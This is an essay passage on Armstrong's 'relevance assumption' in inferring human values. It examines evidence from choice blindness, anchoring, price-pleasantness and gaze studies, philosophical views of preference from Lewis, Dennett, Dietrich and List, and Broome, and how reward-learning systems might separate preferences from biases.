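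Another experiment casts doubt on even that. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including those who later said they had suspected something, the detection rate was still no more than about 26 per cent. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

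Most people who missed a swap explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings or a smile, so those features cannot have been why they picked the other face. Judges who rated the explanations found no clear difference in confidence or detail between trials with a swap and trials without one. Politeness probably doesn't explain why people failed to mention the swap, because most of those who noticed nothing also said afterwards that they would have spotted such a trick.

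The explanations on swapped trials are certainly wrong, but those on unswapped trials may still be right. The experiment does show that a fluent, detailed explanation isn't necessarily accurate, since it would have sounded the same on either kind of trial. Hall and colleagues got similar results in 2010 with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers missed at least half of the swaps even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, so the result isn't limited to faces seen for a few seconds.

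The method of questioning makes a great difference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), but for some choices an interviewer first helped the person recall, step by step, how they had decided. People then detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The interview might have given them access to the actual decision, or they might only have remembered the face better after describing it for several minutes. Either way, the result is a reason to question people in detail soon after they make a choice.

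Careful questioning can also change what it is supposed to measure. *Thinking Too Much* (Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, 1991) reports an experiment in which students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated with experts' rankings at 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. Perhaps they looked for reasons that were easy to put into words and gave those reasons more weight. Agreement with experts isn't the same as knowing one's own taste, but the students who wrote reasons were evidently weighing something different. A chocolate buyer's list may therefore be accurate when they report it and still differ from the list they would have used if nobody had asked.

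Recent work on ordinary choices is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) compared people's descriptions of how they had weighed the features of various options with statistical models of their choices. The descriptions were often quite accurate. In this kind of task, people can see the features and know they are supposed to compare them, much as in the nut scene and unlike in the wheel scene. Such reports may be good evidence that a buyer weighed the nuts but poor evidence that they didn't weigh something else. The relevance assumption depends on the second kind of evidence, because it excludes from a person's values any influence they never weigh.

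### Prices that improve the wine

Brain scans might show what people weigh without relying as much on what they say. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel came close to observing a modeller and an assessor in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (2009). They scanned 37 dieters who had rated foods separately for taste and for health and then chose what to eat. In all of them, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, increased with how much they wanted a food. This activity reflected both taste and health in dieters who mostly resisted unhealthy foods, but only taste in the others. An area further up and to the side was more active when dieters successfully resisted, and the researchers concluded that it affects which qualities of a food the lower area's activity reflects.

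One could describe the upper area as a modeller that adds health to the list and the lower one as an assessor that returns a value. But the scans measure blood flow averaged over millions of cells, so they show that activity in the two areas is related, but not what passes between them. Both areas also do many other things. A dieter's brain may contain a process that works roughly like Armstrong's decision channel, but nobody can check whether "nuts" or "£100" is on it.

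An experiment with wine raises a different difficulty. Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, gave 20 people sips of wine in a scanner. The participants thought they were tasting five Cabernet Sauvignons at different prices, but there were only three. The experimenters presented a $5 wine at both $5 and $45, and a $90 wine at both $90 and $10. People rated the same wine as more pleasant when the price was higher. Activity also rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area that previous studies had linked to pleasantness, but not in areas that register basic taste. When the same people tasted the wines without prices about eight weeks later, they rated the identical wines the same.

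A drinker who is asked how pleasant a wine is presumably tries to judge by taste. If so, the price affects the assessor but isn't on the modeller's list, and the relevance assumption counts it as a bias, like the wheel. Yet the drinker seems to have enjoyed the glass labelled $45 more, so a helpful machine that removes the label takes something away from a drinker who cares about enjoyment.

As with the poison in the diner's soup, the assumption is correct if we hold the effects fixed, because a price that didn't change the drinker's enjoyment probably wouldn't matter to them. But the price usually does change the enjoyment, so an observer who wants to help the drinker has to include enjoyment in the description of the outcome. The observer would have to do the same in the wheel example if chocolate tasted better after the wheel stopped at £100, which an experimenter could test by giving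 people the chocolate to taste.

The scans may not be independent proof of enjoyment, because Plassmann and colleagues identified the brain area as a sign of pleasantness from the correlation between its activity and people's reports of pleasantness. If believing that one is enjoying a wine differs from enjoying it, expecting an expensive wine to be good could raise both the report and the activity without improving the drinker's experience. Still, the scans make it less likely that people merely gave the expensive wine a higher score to avoid looking ignorant.

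### Looking and weighing

Armstrong's modeller either passes a factor on or does not. Research on eye movements suggests that people do something less clear-cut. Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, tracked the eyes of 39 people choosing between pairs of snacks. In their model, evidence for one snack over the other accumulates, with some random noise, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. While the person looks at the left snack, the evidence for it changes on average in proportion to

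L − θR

where L and R are the values of the left and right snacks. While they look at the right snack, it changes in proportion to θL − R. The number θ is the weight of the snack they are not looking at. If looking made no difference, θ would be 1. The best fit to people's choices was about 0.3.

Suppose a buyer values a nut bar at 6 and a plain bar at 5. Looking at the nut bar moves the evidence towards the nut bar at a rate of 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, and looking at the plain bar moves it towards the plain bar at 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. With equal time on each, the buyer tends towards the nut bar. But if something keeps their eyes on the plain bar for more than about 58 per cent of the time, the evidence tends towards the plain bar, even though they value it less.

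People also look longer at what they already prefer, so a correlation between gaze and choice would be weak evidence that looking affects choice. In *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention* (2008), Armel, Aurélie Beaumel and Rangel therefore controlled how long each food was shown. Showing one of two appealing foods for longer made people 6 to 11 per cent more likely to choose it, while showing one of two unappealing foods for longer made them 7 per cent less likely to choose it. Looking at a food seems to amplify its value, whether good or bad.

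Under the relevance assumption, the influence of gaze itself is a bias, because the buyer doesn't weigh the direction of their eyes as a reason to prefer the plain bar. An observer can also calculate the neutral baseline that the wheel scene lacks, by setting θ to 1 to find what the buyer would have chosen if both bars had counted fully. That calculation relies on ratings people gave beforehand while looking at one snack at a time. Some of the gaze effect may be sensible. Frederick Callaway, Rangel and Tom Griffiths argued in 2021 that people's eye movements in such choices are close to those of someone looking wherever more information would help them most.

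Partial weighting is a bigger problem for the pass-through condition. The bar the buyer isn't looking at is still passed on, with 30 per cent of its weight. A feature they glimpse on the label for a fifth of a second might have 5 per cent. The observer has to choose a weight below which a factor no longer counts as passed on, and nothing in the eye-tracking data identifies that cutoff.

It seems better to use a low cut-off than to let each factor matter to the reward function as much as the buyer attended to it. Weighting by attention would avoid a cut-off, but it would imply that people care less about nuts when their phone rings. Attention determines how much a factor affects a particular decision, and a factor can matter a great deal to someone who is barely attending to it, as the sales tax did. With a low cut-off, even slight weighing would keep a factor among the possible values. The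 relevance assumption would then exclude fewer factors, but it would also make fewer mistakes about things people care about and happened to overlook.

### Labels for the parts

Even a perfect brain scanner would not settle which influences a person weighs. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access lets an observer run the agent in any environment and record what it does. White-box access also reveals the agent's algorithm, including its parts and how they connect. Structured white-box access, a term Armstrong coined, adds correct labels for those parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

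An observer with full access to one level knows everything at that level, but needs extra assumptions to move up to the next. Many different algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because one can always add components that do nothing. Engineers who model systems from their inputs and outputs choose whichever model suits their purpose, or decide in advance what type of model to consider. Armstrong accepts that simplicity also works well at this step, but thinks it fails at the next one, where the observer knows the algorithm and has to attach the labels.

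Armstrong's diagram shows why. If an agent has one part called "beliefs" and another called "preferences", and both receive observations and feed the action selector, an observer can swap the labels without changing any connections. Armstrong even calls one part "tuna" to show that a label means nothing by itself. The modeller and assessor can be relabelled in the same way. Someone who called the assessor's direct view of the film a second decision channel would conclude that the buyer had weighed the wheel after all, even though the wiring would be the same.

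Labels need some basis, and Armstrong had earlier suggested naming a part by what it does in other circumstances. A part that always retrieves memories of similar objects, for example, is probably the part that makes comparisons. In the 2020 post he calls such requirements structural assumptions, and he wants to gather enough of them that only something that is clearly a preference could satisfy them all. One of his examples is that sudden changes in people's preferences tend to accompany major personal crises. Each requirement is modest, but it comes from what people already think preferences are like. An observer has to supply it explicitly because it can't be derived from the algorithm.

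Brain researchers label areas by matching activity in them with what people report. Plassmann and colleagues could say that a wine's price affected how pleasant people found it because earlier studies had matched activity in the same area with reports of pleasure. Researchers who use scans because people misreport their reasons are therefore still relying on people's reports. Thousands of reports collected under good conditions can correct a single careless one, but the scans can't be more trustworthy than the assumption that those reports were mostly right.

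The labels can also contain the judgement the observer wants to make. Hare and colleagues describe the upper area in their dieters' brains as exercising self-control, which suggests the dieter really wants to be healthy and the craving gets in the way. A critic of diets could label the same area "social pressure" and say it interferes with what the dieter really wants to eat. Both descriptions fit the same scans, but they differ on which influence is the bias.

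A commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether any part of the agent has to correspond to preferences. Preferences might be something that onlookers calculate from many parts of the algorithm, using a formula that exists only in their heads. Armstrong replied that this would just be a labelled model at another level, and agreed that preferences are a way people interpret one another. That reply is reasonable for preferences in general, but it creates a problem for the relevance assumption. If "what the buyer weighs" is also only an onlooker's summary of a process spread across the brain, then there is no record of what was weighed to inspect, and two onlookers with different formulas could disagree about whether the buyer weighed the wheel.

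Another commenter was more hopeful, and argued that separating a hockey team's aims from its methods makes it much easier to describe what happens when the teams change ends, because the aims reverse and almost everything else stays the same. Any good model of people might contain a division that people find so useful. Armstrong replied that the simplest way to divide up an algorithm probably isn't the best way to separate out its preferences, and that people find their own division easy because they share the mental machinery that produces it. But he also said that it might turn out to be simple after all, and that researchers should investigate this empirically. In the optimistic case, a few structural assumptions would be enough to sort a brain into recognisable parts, while in the pessimistic case preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a large number of labelled examples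 would not separate them.

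## Is the assumption a fact, a definition or a value judgement?

A complete and correctly labelled map of a buyer's mind would show which influences the buyer weighs, but we would still need the relevance assumption to conclude that the others are not part of the buyer's values. Whether the assumption could be proved false depends on what kind of claim it is. It might be part of the definition of "values", a guide to interpreting other people, a hypothesis about how desire works, or a judgement about what people may reasonably care about.

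### Part of the definition of values

Armstrong argues that because nobody can deduce a normative assumption from observation, it is part of the definition of a person's reward function rather than a method for finding one that already existed.

Suppose an observer thinks the chocolate buyer's offers are equally likely to come from an anchoring bias or from a fondness for naming prices near recent numbers. The offers can never shift these odds. Armstrong describes two equivalent ways to add a normative assumption. The observer can start with different odds, or can let certain observations shift the odds further than the rules of probability alone would. Under the relevance assumption, the observer cuts the odds on the fondness to zero after seeing that the wheel is missing from the modeller's list.

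Some definitions are still better than others. Armstrong thinks normative assumptions are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves, but that we can judge how well they define human values. He tested the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random and then says whether they are happy with it. Complaining about the iPhone suggests that they wanted the sword, but it matters whether they are speaking privately or to a beloved relative who just gave them the present. A commenter imagined people with a disorder that makes them regret everything they choose.

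Cases like these count against a definition even though no experiment could refute it. The diner who never weighs the poison and the buyer who never notices the salt are also awkward cases for the relevance assumption. If "values" excluded the poison by definition, the diner would have good reason to want help with something other than their values.

Another commenter remarked that Armstrong seemed to assume moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. A realist could treat the same normative assumptions as attempts to describe what is really valuable, and they could then be false, as any description can.

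Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without extra assumptions. In their version, a person's behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They also express the point in terms of probability. To find how likely a policy π is under a reward function R, an observer has to add up the contributions of all the possible planners:

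P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The observer cannot calculate the sum without first deciding how likely each planner p is. Suppose a buyer pays more for nuts, and the only possible planners are a rational one, with probability *r*, and its negative, with probability 1 − *r*. The buyer's behaviour then has probability *r* if they like nuts and 1 − *r* if they dislike them. It is nine times as likely from a buyer who likes nuts if *r* is 0.9, but equally likely either way if *r* is 0.5. No amount of observed behaviour can show which value of *r* is right.

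However, the comparison with Hume conflates the step from behaviour to wants with the step from wants to what ought to be done. "This smoker wants a cigarette" is a claim about the smoker, and it doesn't follow that anyone ought to provide one. A reward function describes what someone ought to do only if they have already decided to serve the person. Inferring wants from behaviour may be hard for the same reason that identifying a burglar from a footprint is hard, which is that the evidence fits several answers, but that doesn't make the answer a value judgement.

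Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that the first step also contains an "ought". Calling the buyer's £3 offer a bias implies that the buyer ought to have offered something else, given what they want. This is a fair reply, and it explains why dividing behaviour into values and errors is more than description. But this "ought" is about reasoning well by the buyer's own standards, so it doesn't settle whether anyone should correct the offer.

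### A rule for interpreting people

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. Lewis thought an interpretation should satisfy several principles as well as possible. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter gives Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life. These should also make sense of what Karl does.

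Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is similar. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains that someone who takes this stance treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. This works well for predicting the outcome of a Go game played by the program AlphaZero, but physics works better for predicting the paths of planets.

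With the chocolate buyer, the two kinds of charity conflict. An interpreter must either treat the buyer as perfectly rational and give them a strange desire, or give them ordinary desires and accept that they made a mistake. The relevance assumption can serve as a rule that the interpreter should accept the mistake when the modeller leaves the wheel off the list.

We can judge a rule of interpretation by its results, which for Dennett means by how well it predicts. Most interpreters have seen only a little of what a person does, so they can compare how well different interpretations predict the rest. But interpreters who already know a policy in full cannot use this test to choose between decompositions of it.

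Armstrong argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation, or stance, that somebody chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the world. His purpose is to find out what people want in order to satisfy it, and an interpretation that predicts well may be useless for that. He imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and predicts people perfectly. He writes that this AI "would not be wrong" when it concludes that humans are fully rational.

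We rarely notice the difference between these purposes because empathy serves both. Armstrong suggests that we evolved to predict other people by using our own goals and our sense of what is rational because this was easier than evolving a separate process. As a result, an explanation can seem simpler to us than it is. "Thor is angry" is an easy thought for a human, but specifying an angry mind from scratch takes far more information than specifying the laws of electromagnetism.

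The post responded to a commenter called Veedrac, who then objected that some preferences are facts. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and considers anyone who denies this factually mistaken. Veedrac compared preference functions with temperature scales. We could assign higher numbers to colder things, and that scale would be about as simple as the usual one, but some things would still be hotter than others. Veedrac concluded that the arbitrary choices concern the model, not the world. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. He thought it was enough that we have preferences in a subjective sense, which we can partly define using empathy and self-reflection.

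Veedrac seems right about agony. How a life feels gives us a reason to say what direction the person's preference has, much as we can tell from the flow of heat which of two objects is hotter. This is a good argument against the negated reward function, but it doesn't support the relevance assumption. If liking something is a fact about a person, then the buyer whose chocolate lost its salt did like the salt, and excluding salt from their values is a factual mistake.

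If we instead follow Armstrong and judge an interpretation by whether it helps us satisfy people, we need some prior idea of what satisfies them. Someone who applied the relevance assumption to the poisoned soup would presumably abandon the assumption when the diner fell ill, but only because they already believed the diner wanted to be well.

### A hypothesis about desire

Some philosophers might say that a desire just is whatever a person's decision-making system weighs. The relevance assumption would then be nearly true by definition, and researchers would need evidence only to find out where that system is and which influences reach it.

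Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a formal model that comes close to this view. Their agent compares alternatives that have various properties, but focuses on only some of these properties when forming preferences. Dietrich and List call them motivationally salient and write M for the set of them. Their central axiom is "Only motivationally salient properties motivate." If two alternatives *x* and *y* have exactly the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them:

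if {P in M : *x* has P} = {P in M : *y* has P}, then *x* ~ *y*

Let *x* be paying £2 for the bar after the wheel stops at £100, and *y* be paying £2 for it after the wheel stops at £0.01. If the number on the wheel is not salient and nothing else differs, the axiom implies that the buyer is indifferent between *x* and *y*. The relevance assumption also implies that *x* and *y* have equal rewards. We can derive the assumption from the axiom by adding only that the salient properties are the ones on the modeller's list.

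Dietrich and List's second axiom is that making a property salient never changes the agent's preference between two alternatives that both lack it. They also suppose that if two sets of properties can each be salient, so can the set of properties common to both. They prove that the two axioms then hold exactly when a single ranking of combinations of properties, which they call the weighing relation, generates the agent's preferences whatever is salient.

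For example, a cake can be sweet, healthy, both or neither. One agent's weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. When both properties are salient, the agent prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. When only sweetness is salient, the agent prefers the sweet cake and is indifferent to whether a sweet cake is also healthy. An observer who applied the relevance assumption at that moment would conclude that health doesn't matter to the agent, even though the agent ranks it above sweetness.

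Shoppers who overlook sales tax are in much the same position. In this model, the weighing relation stays stable while salience changes, so it is the better place to look for a person's values. The relevance assumption is therefore more plausible as a hypothesis if it excludes only factors that are never salient to the person, rather than every factor missing from a single list. That version no longer excludes the tax, and it still excludes the wheel for ordinary buyers. It also still excludes salt that somebody enjoys for twenty years without noticing.

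Dietrich and List consider the worry that their model could explain any behaviour. They answer that it makes testable predictions once researchers add a hypothesis about which properties can be salient together, which situations make them salient, or how the agent weighs them. For instance, if at most three properties can be salient at once, the agent can rank alternatives on at most 2³ = 8 levels, and a ninth level would refute the model and hypothesis together. Researchers would then have to decide whether to give up the model or the hypothesis, as in any other science.

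The model is less helpful for deciding whether the anchored buyer has made a mistake, because it assumes that people choose what they prefer. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain framing effects by changes in salience. On that account, the buyer offers more after seeing £100 either because the number itself is salient or because it changes which properties of the chocolate are salient, perhaps by making the buyer think of luxury. Neither explanation makes the higher offer an error. A psychologist who accepted the axiom would need a separate account of error before calling the wheel's influence a bias.

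It is also unclear what makes a property salient. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz imagines someone who chooses coffee over peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup is salient predicts the same preference. Dietrich and List could say that the salient properties are the person's reasons, but then they could not use salience to explain what a reason is.

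If "weighs" just means "desires", the relevance assumption is also true by definition, and we learn nothing about anyone from it. To test it, researchers need a way to tell what a person weighs without relying on what they desire. Dietrich and List mention attention, awareness, emotional response and qualitative understanding as possible bases for salience, and they allow that people may focus on a property unconsciously. If researchers chose attention, they could check whether people make an effort to get things they never attend to when choosing, and whether they are disappointed to miss them. If this happened often, it would be evidence against the assumption.

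Schwarz also points out that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but that people care about staying warm and dry. The model's salient properties include warmth and dryness but not rain. Armstrong's modeller would presumably list the rain as well, so its list cannot be the same as the set of salient properties.

### A judgement about what may matter

Perhaps people dismiss the wheel's influence because they think nobody *should* care where it stopped. John Broome's work on rational preference shows what this judgement involves and why many philosophers would resist it.

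In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes Humeans as believing that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but object to certain combinations. For example, they think someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A.

Broome had argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that this moderate position is unstable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to go in a circle. But Maurice thinks it would look cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, and sees nothing cowardly in staying at home when he could visit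 Rome. If these are two different outcomes, his ranking is consistent:

1. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering

Anyone can remove any circle of preferences by describing the outcomes more finely. If every such description is acceptable, the rule against circular preferences forbids nothing.

Broome suggests two solutions. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under a rational requirement of indifference, the outcomes can be different, but a person must be indifferent between them unless some difference makes a preference rational. On either approach, somebody has to judge whether avoiding the look of cowardice is a good enough reason for Maurice's preference. Broome concludes that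 moderate Humeans can't accept such judgements about particular preferences, so they must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

The relevance assumption has the form of a requirement of indifference, since the buyer must value a £2 offer equally wherever the wheel stopped. But Broome would ask whether the wheel's position could make it rational for anyone to prefer one outcome to the other, while Armstrong asks whether the person modelling this buyer listed it. Dietrich and List's model allows both questions because it separates the properties that motivate an agent from those that ought to, according to some normative standard.

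James Dreier's defence of moderate Humeanism, which Mamou discusses, is closer to Armstrong's approach. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares how those two options are related. If he does, his preferences can be rational, but they are irrational if he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed it but didn't care about the relation. An ordinary chocolate buyer would fail a similar test, because they don't offer £3 out of concern for the wheel. A Humean can therefore call the wheel's influence an error without ruling out any preference.

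Dreier also proposes a more precise test, which Maurice passes only if he ranks staying at home when he could have gone to Rome above going mountaineering, although he could never face that choice. Mamou objects that this test can miss a person's real reason. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but hers arise because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in every case and so fail the test, even though her preferences make sense. A test that covered everyone's reasons would require people to consider many impossible choices.

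Mamou argues that standard decision theory presupposes a description of the choice that captures everything relevant to the agent, and that identifying such descriptions requires a separate theory. The relevance assumption is a modest theory of this kind, because the modeller's list is the agent's own description of what is relevant.

No experiment can refute a judgement about what may matter. To challenge it, a critic has to describe someone who cares about the supposedly irrelevant factor and whose concern we can understand. The buyer who finds it amusing to let a wheel set their prices is a reasonable candidate. Broome could reply that the amusement makes the preference rational, whereas a Humean would not ask the buyer to justify it.

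### The agent that weighs the wheel

All these approaches can support the same conclusion about the wheel for an ordinary buyer. They lead to different conclusions about Armstrong's reversed agent, which names the same prices but has a modeller that lists the wheel and omits the nuts.

| How we understand the assumption | The wheel | The nuts |
|---|---|---|
| As part of a definition | Possible value | Source of bias |
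| As a rule for interpreting others as we would ourselves | Source of bias | Preference |
| As a hypothesis about desire | Probable desire | Interference |
| As a judgement like Broome's about what may matter | Should not matter | May matter |

If the assumption is part of a definition, the verdict follows from the agent's list. Armstrong accepts the verdict in *Anchoring vs Taste*. Someone who finds it absurd has a reason to propose a different definition, but has not shown that Armstrong made a factual error.

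Interpreters who assume the agent has the desires they would have in its place will conclude that it likes nuts, and its prices give them no evidence against this. Armstrong can avoid this conclusion because he doesn't regard the agent as human.

If we treat the assumption as a psychological hypothesis, the verdict depends on whether the agent really weighs its options in the part we call the modeller. If the agent went looking for hazelnuts and never showed interest in wheels, we should suspect that we had labelled its parts wrongly.

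For Broome, the agent would be at fault for weighing the wheel at all, unless something about the wheel's position made it rational to care. Anyone who dismisses the wheel's effect on ordinary buyers because they think nobody should care about wheels has to criticise the reversed agent too. Armstrong doesn't criticise it, so his rule can't rest on that judgement.

The assumption seems best understood as part fact and part choice. Once we define weighing, whether a buyer weighs the wheel is a psychological fact that observers can get wrong. Leaving unweighed influences out of the buyer's values is a choice about how to use that fact, and it is sensible for the wheel but bad for the poison.

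### Whose judgement decides?

If the relevance assumption involves a choice, somebody has to make it, and people judge rationality differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of them.

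Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any division of behaviour into values and errors reflects whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and even how someone had just presented the issue to them. This also applies when people judge themselves, and they tend to overlook their own biases. Asking the buyer is therefore not a neutral way to settle what the buyer values.

The relevance assumption reduces the problem because it leaves many particular decisions to each person's modeller. A panel of judges might disagree about the rude seller in *Three anchorings*, but under the assumption, whether his manners remain a possible value depends on each buyer's own list. Outsiders choose only the general rule, though it can still exclude something a buyer would insist on keeping.

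Suppose the buyer tells a friend to offer £3 at an auction, but the friend offers £1 because she knows the buyer had just seen the wheel stop at £100. Her defence depends on how she understands the assumption. If it is a psychological hypothesis, she can show the buyer that their offers rise and fall with the number on the wheel, and the buyer can dispute her evidence. If it is a definition, she can only explain how she uses the word "values", which gives the buyer no reason to accept the lower offer. If it is a rule of interpretation, she can say that most people would understand the buyer as she did, but this buyer may be unusual. If it is a value judgement that nobody should care about a wheel, the buyer can fairly ask why she should decide that.

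Even if she is right that the wheel biased the buyer, it doesn't follow that she was entitled to change the offer. That depends on further judgements, such as how much the mistake would have cost and whether people have a right to make mistakes with their own money. The comparison with Hume obscured this step from what someone wants to what ought to be done. The relevance assumption also doesn't justify choosing £1 over any other price.

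She would have done better to tell the buyer about the wheel and ask again. A buyer who then changed the offer would have corrected the mistake themselves. A buyer who repeated it might still be under the wheel's influence, but she would need much stronger grounds to overrule a decision they had reconsidered. When a diner is about to swallow poisoned soup, a bystander may have no time to ask and should knock the spoon away. The harm justifies this, even though the relevance assumption, taken literally, leaves the poison out of the diner's values.

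## What does the assumption change for a machine that learns from human behaviour?

The friend who bids for the chocolate buyer can mention the wheel and ask again, but a machine that learns from thousands of recorded offers often has nobody to ask. Its designers must therefore decide in advance which influences to leave out of the values it infers. They can do this by choosing what information the reward function receives, by modelling those influences as sources of error, or by adding a penalty during training.

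### Three ways to leave out the wheel

The simplest option is to give the reward function only the offer and a description of the bar, so that its value can't vary with the wheel. But the wheel still affected the offers in the training data. Suppose nuts add £1 to a buyer's offer and a high number on the wheel adds another £1. If the wheel happened to stop at £100 whenever the bar had nuts, and at £0.01 whenever it didn't, the system would estimate that nuts are worth £2. Its reward function would satisfy the relevance assumption but overvalue nuts. This particular error averages out if the number on the wheel is unrelated to what is in the bar.

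Designers can instead record the wheel's number and assign its influence to the planner. They might assume that each offer is the bar's value to the buyer plus an error that depends on the wheel's number. The system then estimates both parts and treats only the first as the buyer's values. To separate the £1 for nuts from the £1 for the wheel, it needs some offers for nutty bars after low numbers, or for plain bars after high ones.

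The last option is to let the reward function receive everything but penalise it for responding to the wheel. During training, the system minimises

prediction error + λ[R(*a*, *x*, *y*) − R(*a*, *x*′, *y*)]²

where *a* is an offer, *x* and *x*′ are two numbers on the wheel, *y* is everything else, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As λ grows, the reward function comes closer to satisfying the relevance assumption exactly. A small λ lets the wheel keep some influence if the data strongly support it.

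### Inferring preferences and biases together

Researchers tried the error-model approach first. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* described the walker who gives in to a doughnut shop on the way to another restaurant. In the paper's model, the agent divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the agent takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same sums count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the $110.

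In Evans and colleagues' model, the delay affects the agent's planning but not its utility function. The model therefore contains a relevance assumption, applied to everyone, that being close does not make a doughnut worth more. Under Armstrong's version, whether the delay matters to a doughnut's value would depend on the person. Someone who thinks "I want it now" is weighing the delay, so it could be one of their values.

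Their program considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting and amount of random error. Some agents are "naive" and don't foresee that they will give in. Others are "sophisticated" and take a longer route to avoid passing the shop. If θ stands for all these features of an agent, then by Bayes' rule

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

The program calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed route, and multiplies this by how plausible the agent was to begin with. Suppose someone heads for a vegetarian café by the short route but stops for doughnuts. A naive agent would set out that way only if it liked the café more than doughnuts, and would stop only if the difference was too small for it to resist the shop. The error therefore helps the program infer the agent's preference.

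In one test, the agent ate doughnuts on two outings and went to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so this result barely supports the program. In a larger experiment, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for a single doughnut stop. But they had already seen the agent take efficient routes to the café twice, so they had evidence of what it wanted before they explained the stop.

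### Learning the errors from examples

A designer who doesn't know which errors people make might try to learn them from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network in their grid experiments, using six kinds of simulated agent, each with and without random noise in its choices. In one version, the network trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.

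The known rewards take the place of a relevance assumption. If an agent keeps stopping at a square that the researchers have labelled as a small reward, the network must model the stop as a result of the agent's planning.

The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards. The table gives this score as a percentage of the maximum for some of the agents.

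| Simulated agent | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choices | Network, assumes perfect choices | Network, assumes random noise | Network, learns from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naive about temptation | 96.1 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naive, with noise | 47.7 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Average of all 12 agents | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

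For agents without noise, the figures support the researchers' conclusion that the network lost more from imprecise planning than it gained from what it learned. The exact planner ignored these agents' biases but still scored at least 96 per cent for all of them except the short-sighted one. In such simple grids, a biased agent often reaches the best square anyway. But the exact planner did very badly with some noisy agents, and on average the network that learned from known rewards did best.

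The researchers also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This worked fairly well if they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent. Without that initial training, the score fell to about zero, because nothing prevented the network from learning the negated rewards.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Human errors are more complicated than any of these models, so it matters how much damage a wrong model does. *Human irrationality* tested this with simulated people, including drivers who might care a lot or a little about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead behaved in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. Among drivers who planned only a short way ahead, one who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged between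 two cars. An observer who knew how these drivers planned could therefore learn a lot about their preferences from their mistakes.

The observer did better knowing that someone was short-sighted than assuming random errors, even with the wrong formula for short-sightedness. For the relevance assumption, this suggests that a machine may benefit from knowing that a wheel distorts offers, even if its estimate of the distortion is rough.

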